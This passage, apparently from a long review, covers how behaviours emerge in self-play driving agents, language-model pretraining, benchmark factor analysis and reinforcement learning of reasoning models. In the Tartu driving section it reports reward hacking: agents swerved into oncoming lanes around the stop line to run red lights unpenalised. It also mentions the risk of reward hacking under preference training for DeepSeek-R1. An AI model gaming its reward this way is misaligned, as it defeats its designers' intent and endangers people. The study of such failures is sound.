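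Later work suggests that neither Gigaflow's exact reward nor its enormous scale is essential. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8, using a simpler reward and about a thousandth of the data. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) reached 94.19 with a method similar to Gigaflow's. Its simulator adds scripted roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road, which is another way to address the exposure problem.

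### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their agents earn reward for reaching points on a route, for moving, and for staying near the centre of a lane and parallel to it. They lose reward for hitting vehicles or the edge of the road, for harsh acceleration and for crossing a red stop line. Most of the reward weights are random, as in Gigaflow. The reward has no term for giving way at a junction, stopping at a stop sign or letting pedestrians cross.

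The researchers trained a transformer and a simpler network called Deep Sets. The table compares their scores with Gigaflow's, all out of 100.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Factors other than the reward may explain much of the gap. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the transformer had 57 years of driving experience compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu agents had never seen those maps. But the transformer collided about as rarely in CARLA as Gigaflow did, and lost most of its points by leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

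Sisask and colleagues built scenarios on the Tartu map to find out which rules the transformer had learned. In 128 of them, the car started in the wrong lane for a turn it had to make, and in 127 of those it moved to the correct lane before turning. Training did not directly reward this, but turning from the correct lane helps a car reach its next point without a collision.

In another 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction on a collision course, and one of them faced a line where it should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road, the opposite of what the line requires. Hiding the lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one scenario.

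The agents had learned to avoid each other at junctions without learning the human rule for who goes first. If crossing at once is worth 1 and crossing after a short wait is worth 0.95, the two cars together earn 1.95 whichever one waits. The reward therefore doesn't favour the human rule, just as the reward in CoinRun didn't favour the coin over the end of the level. Any rule works if both cars follow it, and in self-play both cars have the same network.

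When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the agents stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking, they drove across in front in 15% of cases, stopped in 14% and passed behind in 71%. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision without losing much time, but many pedestrians would find it alarming.

### Stop signs and red lights

The researchers watched recordings of 117 cases in which their policy broke CARLA's stop-sign rule. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction that the car needed to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

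Most of these cars therefore gave way when they needed to, but did not follow the convention of always stopping at the sign. People have to stop even at a junction that looks empty, partly because they may have missed someone. The simulated agents receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so stopping at an empty junction only delays them. The omission was also deliberate, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, and the researchers did not want their car to stop at every yield sign.

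The training reward included a penalty for red lights, but it did not prevent every violation in the test. The researchers reviewed 110 violations by the transformer and estimate that 84% came from a mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's. Training penalised the agent if any part of the car was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes, so an agent could obey the training rule and still lose points in the test.

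The other 16% were reward hacking. In the simulator, the red stop line covers only the lanes that enter the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. The designers had meant to forbid entering the junction on red but had penalised only crossing the stop line. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red.

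Gigaflow broke very few red-light or stop-sign rules in CARLA. Its treatment of red lights seems to have been almost the same as in Tartu, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why its cars did not use the same loophole. For stop signs, the main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty, but the detailed list in its appendix has one only for red lights. If there was no such penalty, a larger network with far more training somehow learned to stop at the signs anyway. The Tartu results therefore show only that a convention can fail to emerge.

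### Conventions that do not serve the reward

In both racing and road driving, agents learned behaviour that nobody had rewarded directly when it helped them earn other rewards. Sophy learned to block and to use the slipstream, and the Tartu cars learned to choose the right lane and to avoid each other at junctions. Sportsmanship and obeying stop signs did not necessarily help, because ramming an opponent or ignoring an empty junction could earn as much reward or more. If a convention does not help an agent earn reward, it is safest to assume that the agent will not learn it unless the designers add a reward term for it.

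*TerraZero* includes such terms, including one that penalises agents at stop signs unless they slow almost to a halt for a certain time. Its agents also drove on the left where the map required it, without being explicitly trained to. This is only an apparent counterexample, because the map contains the direction of each lane and the reward penalises driving against it, so following the convention avoided a penalty.

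Adding a term requires someone to define the convention, and this can be difficult. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way properly, much as Sophy's makers could not define blame. An alternative is to learn conventions from recordings of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their agents a very simple reward, +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first trained a separate network to imitate human drivers, and then added a penalty during self-play for departing from what it would do:

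penalty = λ Σ τ(a) log( τ(a) / π(a) )

Here τ(a) is the imitator's probability of an action, π(a) is the agent's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator slows down at a junction 90% of the time and otherwise drives on. If the agent slows down half the time, the sum is about 0.37. If it slows down only 10% of the time, the sum is about 1.76. The agent can still depart from human habits, but only if it gains enough reward by doing so.

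The researchers tested the agents among replayed recordings of real traffic. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%. A system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6%. A small amount of human data therefore seems to reduce collisions substantially when self-play has already taught the agent to drive.

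With 30 minutes of data, however, the agents left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%, and the share of scenarios they completed without any accident hardly changed. The recorded drivers also could not react to the agents, so the test shows whether the agents fit in with what people did, but not how people would respond to them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that self-play often makes driving policies overfit to their own patterns of behaviour. A fuller test would put the agents in traffic with people or programs that drive differently and can respond to them.

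## Language-model pretraining: how one loss yields many abilities

The driving agents learned mainly from rewards, whereas large language models begin with imitation. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they go through an enormous amount of human text, predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in turn.

For each prediction, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.01 if p is 99%, 0.69 if p is 50%, and 3.0 if p is 5%. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over all the text. This average is a single number, like the score in Pong, with no separate terms for grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of the world.

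Good prediction requires such abilities anyway. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, point out that predicting a conversation between two physicists takes some knowledge of physics. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, because there are too many sums to memorise. The argument resembles the one in *Reward is enough*, with text as the rich environment. But the Kangaroo agents never received the reward they needed, and pretraining avoids this problem because a language model gets feedback on every token, including tokens it would not have produced itself.

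The feedback on one token can also train abilities that help elsewhere. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides the training signal into three parts. The first improves the prediction of the next token. The second improves later predictions that reuse what the model computed at the current position. The third arises because the same weights process every position, so a change that helps at one position affects all the others. A model can therefore learn to represent things that don't help predict the next token.

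The pretraining loss is an average that counts every token equally, whether it is a comma or the answer to an arithmetic problem. An ability that is rarely needed to predict the text can therefore lower the loss only slightly, however much people value it.

### Why learning comes in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly because each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Suppose the network learns to list the properties of animals and plants. The strongest pattern in the data might separate animals from plants, because many properties depend on that distinction, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

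Call the strength of a pattern in the data *s*, and the strength that the network has learned so far *u*. In the simplest case, *u* is the product of two equal weights, one in each layer, and it grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

Time here is in units of a learning time constant, which is longer when the training steps are smaller. The factor *s − u* is the error that remains. The factor *u* appears because each layer affects the output only through the other. When the second layer's weight is close to zero, a change to the first makes almost no difference, so both weights receive only a weak training signal. Learning therefore starts very slowly, speeds up and then slows down again as the error disappears. From a small starting value *a*, the network reaches half the pattern's final strength at time

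ln(s/a − 1) / (2s)

The table gives the results for three patterns that all start from *a* = 0.001.

| Strength of the pattern | Half learned | From 10% to 90% learned | Squared error before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 1 |

The network learns 90% of the strongest pattern before it learns 10% of the next. The total error falls from about 21 to about 5, then to about 1 and finally to 0, with a pause before each drop. Nobody ordered the data by difficulty, and the network had only one error to reduce. The stages come from the network's two layers of weights. A network with one layer would learn half of each pattern by time 0.69, whatever the pattern's strength.

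The size of the network also matters. A network with only two units in the middle learns the two strongest patterns but never the third. It still lacks that ability when training has reduced its error as far as possible.

In simulations, a nonlinear network learned the same data in much the same way, but Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes later work in which linear networks reproduced some features of how children learn concepts, such as making broad distinctions before fine ones. Language models are far from linear, and their training data contain overlapping patterns. The equations explain why one loss can produce a sequence of abilities, but they do not predict when a particular model will learn to add.

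### How one feature can starve another

In Saxe and colleagues' solution, the patterns do not interfere, so the network eventually learns the weak ones if it has enough capacity. But with the loss that language models use, learning one feature early can keep a later one from developing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation.

This happens because each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If one feature has raised p from 50% to 99%, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so any other feature that predicts the same answer now gets hardly any training. The update rule for the imaginary platform game contains the same factor, so an agent that already jumps 99% of the time because it sees a cloud learns little from the pit below.

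*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces how much the network ends up learning of the weaker one. It illustrated this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The book contains everything a network needs to learn chess, but the network can reach zero loss either by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, nothing pushes it to use the rest of the book.

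In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 91.1% right in training and 23.7% in the test. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that training no longer pushes it to learn more. With the penalty, the network got 68.4% right in the test, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. It had learned the shapes as well as the colours. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test images, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause of the failure than about how to prevent it in practice.

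Starvation can also help, because ignoring weak features keeps a network from fitting quirks of its training data, as long as the strong features stay reliable. Text is also less likely than a marked chess book to have one cue that predicts everything, and wherever a cue fails, the loss stays high and training continues. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) accordingly reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, make much slower progress on meaning because syntax dominates the updates.

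### Smooth curves made of sudden steps

If networks learn in stages, one might expect a language model's loss to fall in steps, but the average falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues proposed that the smooth curve adds up a great many small steps. Their hypothesis has three parts:

- Prediction depends on separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
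- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which text requires the *k*th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

So after a model has learned *n* quanta, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to *n*^−α. If α is 0.4, predicting text requires the tenth quantum about a twenty-fifth as often as the first. A model then has to learn 5.7 times as many quanta to halve its avoidable loss.

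The researchers tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. The input is a string of 600 ones and zeros. The first 500 digits indicate the task, and the other 100 are the data. Each task is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular data digits is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three digits doesn't help, so there is no partly correct method to learn along the way. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more common tasks, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) connects this problem to the equations for two-layer linear networks.

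Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated the experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in the average was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in a typical task. Frequent tasks usually came first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The researchers also added difficulty to the account. A network's priority for learning a skill is

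priority = share of examples that need the skill / difficulty given what the network already knows

Suppose 10% of examples need one skill and 4% need another, but the more common skill is five times as difficult. Dividing frequency by difficulty gives priorities of 0.10 / 5 = 0.02 and 0.04 / 1 = 0.04, so the network learns the rarer skill first. Learning one skill can also make others easier to learn. For example, computing x⁸ may be very hard for a network to learn directly, but much easier once it can square a number.

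This gives the training data a large influence on how a network does a task. In another experiment, a network could solve a compound task by reusing its solution to a simpler one or by learning the whole task separately. When compound tasks were about as common as simple ones, the network learned the simple ones first. When compound tasks were five times as common, a network learned most of them first, and its losses suggested that it had learned each one directly. The kinds of task and the loss were the same in both cases, but only the network trained on the more even mix seems to have built its abilities out of reusable parts.

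The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family. The loss dropped abruptly at a certain size on some tokens, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that this is because most predictions depend on several quanta. That may be true, but the loss would also fall gradually if skills were not discrete, so the result does not favour the hypothesis. The account is only approximate even on the artificial problem. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the loss fell with training at rates between those predicted by the quanta model and by a competing model, and that the rates depended on the settings of the training algorithm.

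### What language models learn first

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 snapshots of language models, taken at different points in training, with simple predictors. These included word frequency and n-grams, which predict a word from the few words before it, for instance by counting how often "tea" followed "cup of" in the training text. The models' predictions first came to resemble those based on word frequency alone, then those based on two-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest tested. As the models came to match longer sequences, they moved away from shorter ones, and larger models moved further. Relying on crude cues early in training evidently did not permanently prevent the models from learning better ones. Three different network architectures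 went through the same phases, as did models of very different sizes.

Word frequency, n-grams and similarity of meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. The test could have missed other abilities, though, because it used ordinary words in ordinary sentences, where such cues work well. A model that could also do arithmetic would differ from these predictors on only a few tokens, so the average would barely change.

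Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested ten models on 91 small tasks throughout pretraining to find out when such abilities appear. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned to copy first, then to change letters and word forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs, even though the models came from four families with different training data. AlphaZero's chess network, discussed earlier, showed a similar regularity, learning to weigh material before king safety.

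In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. It learned the combination before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. Liu and colleagues could predict a combined task's learning curve fairly well from tasks that the model represented similarly. When they used only simple tasks, the prediction errors grew for every model, which suggests that combining operations is partly a separate ability.

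The models learned the tasks in a common order when learning a task meant reaching a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but their orders agreed much less when it meant reaching a certain fraction of each model's own best accuracy. A common order is also not evidence of separate skills, because models with one steadily rising general ability would all pass the tasks in order of difficulty.

### One ability or several

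Another way to look for separate abilities is to compare many finished models on many benchmarks. After pretraining, these models were also trained on correct answers and human preferences, so the comparisons reflect the whole training process, not pretraining alone.

Researchers usually analyse the scores with factor analysis, starting from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, a single number for each model can reproduce most of the table. The method finds the numbers that reproduce as much of the table as possible, called the first factor, then does the same for what remains, and so on. In principal component analysis, the simplest version of the method, the largest factor for two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 explains (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the variation. Random numbers also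 produce small factors, so researchers usually keep only those larger than chance would produce.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for human intelligence in 1904. In people, it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In language models, it usually explains more. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found about 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and found no further factor worth keeping.

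Other studies find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three are larger than chance would produce. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the number of factors depends on the statistical model. One version gave a dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tests share, and another gave three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. The dominant factor also partly tracked the language models' size.

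Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a general factor explained about half the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second factor was much smaller, only just larger than would be expected by chance. Models that scored high on the second factor were relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics but good at using computers and completing office tasks. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic had developed for such work.

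The type of benchmark also affects how much models' scores reflect their overall strength. *DEPART* (2026) compared models in many languages and found that differences in overall strength accounted for 66.7% of the variation on tests of language understanding. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. These deviations were typically about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference in overall strength. A model that is good at mathematics may therefore be mediocre at common sense.

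### Why a general factor is not a general ability

A general factor describes differences between models, and it can explain much of that variation even if the abilities inside each model are separate. Newer phones tend to have better cameras, screens and batteries, so one factor would explain most of the differences between phones. But a phone's camera can break without affecting its battery, because they are different parts.

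Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the correlations between benchmarks. One underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers the Claude factor slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

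Several features of the data inflate the general factor. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping text, and that developers work towards known benchmarks and try to make each model better than the last. Human test-takers are not successive versions of one another. In Krakauer's analysis by period, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later group is so small that the fall may be due to chance.

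The same dispute exists about people. Krakauer describes Godfrey Thomson's old alternative to Spearman's theory, in which each test draws on many small processes. The tests correlate because they share some of these processes, even though no single ability causes success on all of them. If the quanta hypothesis is right, a general factor would arise in the same way, because a model that has learned more quanta does better on every benchmark that needs them.

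To tell whether a model's abilities are separate, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the others. For example, training SIMA 2 on games made it better at games but worse at mathematics and science. This is hard to explain if a single ability underlies all three, although training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to how its abilities are organised.

### Easy questions asked many times

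Benchmark averages also hide how consistently a model succeeds. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change its details but need the same ability. The researchers asked each question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

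| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some fall is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 attempts fails the family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random over all its attempts, it would pass only about 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the families. It passes 92.4%, so it must repeatedly miss the same few questions. It answers 97.5% of individual questions correctly four times in a row. If the remaining questions all fell in the same families, it would pass about 97.5% of families, and if they were scattered at random, it would pass about 0.975⁴ = 90%. The actual pass rate is closer to the figure for random scattering.

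The same is true of the other leading models. Failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family, and when a leading model fails a family, it usually gets just one question wrong. Different models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers out of 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11. These models have at least some of the ability, but a small change in circumstances can make them fail. In Shepherd's terms, they have great height but less depth.

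About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it helps less when the model has misread the image. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the share of families passed from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

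Vision is also a set of abilities, which a model can have to different degrees. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21. GPT-6 Astra ranked first or joint first in 14 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in others, including colour perception. In an earlier round, eight models all failed 16% of the questions on each of three attempts.

In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, when given a well-known riddle with a crucial detail changed, it gave the original riddle's answer. This is very close to what Ryle meant by habit. One might also expect this from training on text in which a riddle's opening is nearly always followed by the same solution, though the study did not trace these mistakes to pretraining.

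Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so these are not a fair sample of easy questions. The study also does not show that models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, less than the best models, even though the researchers had removed questions that too many people got wrong. The researchers did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they made. Before the researchers removed any questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did some of their best work on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest categories.

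## Reasoning models trained on correct answers: new skills or sharper old ones

After pretraining a language model, developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or by running code on test cases. This training has produced reasoning models, which write out their working, often at great length, before answering.

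Researchers disagree about whether training on correct answers teaches a model new skills or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining.

### How correct answers change a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially simple case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to marking where the reasoning began and ended, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

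For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares them with one another. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare correct answer has a stronger effect than a common one.

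Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a wasted step in a correct answer as much as a useful one. But if answers that include checking are correct more often than others, training over many questions makes checking more common.

If all 16 answers are wrong, each one's score equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from therefore have no effect on it. The model also learns nothing when every answer is right. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,000 mathematics problems, and it was soon answering about 75% of them correctly on every attempt. As in XLand, the useful tasks are those that the agent sometimes solves.

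### Longer reasoning and mixed languages

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score, when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also wrote much longer solutions, in which it rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in these passages. In one solution, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again.

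The researchers did not reward length or self-checking. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its work because doing so helped it get answers right, much as AlphaZero learned to protect its king because that helped it win. But the researchers' choices also mattered, since both the score and the length of the solutions jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length about four-fifths of the way through training.

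Self-checking may also have begun as imitation. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A correct answer earned the same reward whether it was in one language or both, so training did not discourage mixing them. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, further training on general tasks such as writing, and a reward based on predicted human preferences. The table compares the two models' scores, in per cent.

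| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

In Shepherd's terms, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had great height in mathematics but little breadth beyond problems with checkable answers. Adding breadth made some results worse. The readable examples raised the instruction-following score from 46.6% to 71.7% but at first cut the AIME score to 59.0%, and the language reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the last 400 training steps because longer training on it could lead to reward hacking.

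### Why many attempts suggest sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after training on correct answers, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

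If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The following invented example has two problems, one moderately hard and one very hard.

| Model | Hard problem, one attempt | Very hard problem, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

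The trained model does much better on a single attempt because it now reliably solves the hard problem. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves that problem too, and it usually solves the very hard one, which the trained model now rarely solves. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

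On AIME 2024, the base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. If training had taught new methods, the trained models should have solved some problems that the base models could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. For two of the AIME problems, the researchers also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the solutions the base model itself tended to write. This suggests that training had sharpened the model by moving probability towards solutions it could already produce.

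A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the correct number after faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

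Another comparison shows that pass@k can detect new abilities. When a model was trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts, so it had no outside source of unfamiliar methods.

Training also makes a model's answers less varied, but this explains only part of the loss of rare solutions. The gap remained when the researchers made the trained model's answers as random as the base model's. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The researchers left open whether much longer training would change these results, and most of the models they tested were far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

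### How better steps can produce a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argued in February 2026 that sharpening can itself create new abilities. If a problem needs several steps and each succeeds independently, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances for the steps. Five steps that each succeed 30% of the time give

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

so the model solves the problem in about 0.24% of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the result is

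0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. The steps have become a little over twice as reliable, but the model now solves the whole problem about 70 times as often.

To test this, the researchers trained models only on single steps and tested them on chains of two to five. They invented four systems of rules so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, each element is three letters, and the model adds letters by their position in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Since A counts as 0, adding B to C gives D. The other three used coded movements along a line, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

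Wang and colleagues looked at chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training on single steps, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the chains they solved. They had never earned a reward for completing a chain, so they cannot have learned these solutions by repeating successful chains. The product of the success rates for the separate steps also predicted success on the whole chain well (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96).

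The same training made some single steps less reliable. Llama and Gemma models improved a great deal on steps they had been bad at, but noticeably lost reliability on some they had already mastered. Wang and colleagues call this capability erosion and trace it to the objective, which is the average reward over all problems. Suppose that training raises one skill from 40% to 80% and lowers another from 95% to 75%. The average rises from 67.5% to 77.5%, so the update counts as progress. But a chain that uses the second skill five times now succeeds only 24% of the time, down from 77%. (The figures are invented.)

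Training on an average reward can lead to this trade but doesn't have to, since Qwen models had the same objective and lost much less. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's answers were more consistent to begin with, though they did not test that explanation. They also think the earlier pass@k results arose because training pushed some problems towards certain success and others towards failure, as in the two-problem example.

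### Which solutions come first

Multiplying the steps treats a chain as a list, but solutions can also differ in how their parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4, 5 and 7, one way to make 24 is (5 + 3) × (7 − 4), which is balanced because it joins two small calculations. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, a solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3), which is right-heavy because nearly all the calculation comes after the first division sign.

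The researchers trained Qwen models on puzzles with three or four numbers, in which each solution structure was about equally common. Every correct solution earned the same reward, but the models mastered balanced structures first and right-heavy ones last. Among the smallest model's four-number answers with division as the main operation, 88% were correct for balanced structures, 77% for left-heavy ones and 61% for right-heavy ones.

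Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to writing from left to right. To write 8 / (3 − 8/3), a model has to commit to the first division before it has written the calculation that makes that division useful. Models that learned from worked examples mastered the structures in a different order, so the order does not depend only on the puzzles.

The models also learned to combine familiar parts in new ways. The researchers removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles, and a model still learned to produce them correctly, first the three-number version and later the longer ones. Before training, the model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even with far more attempts than it had in training. It seems to have had little or no ability to tell when to use them.

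Pass@k can hide this difference because a puzzle counts as solved under pass@32 whether the model succeeds once in 32 attempts or every time. Early in training, the models produced most of the structures for five-number puzzles at least once, but they took much longer to use them reliably.

### Why the parts must exist first

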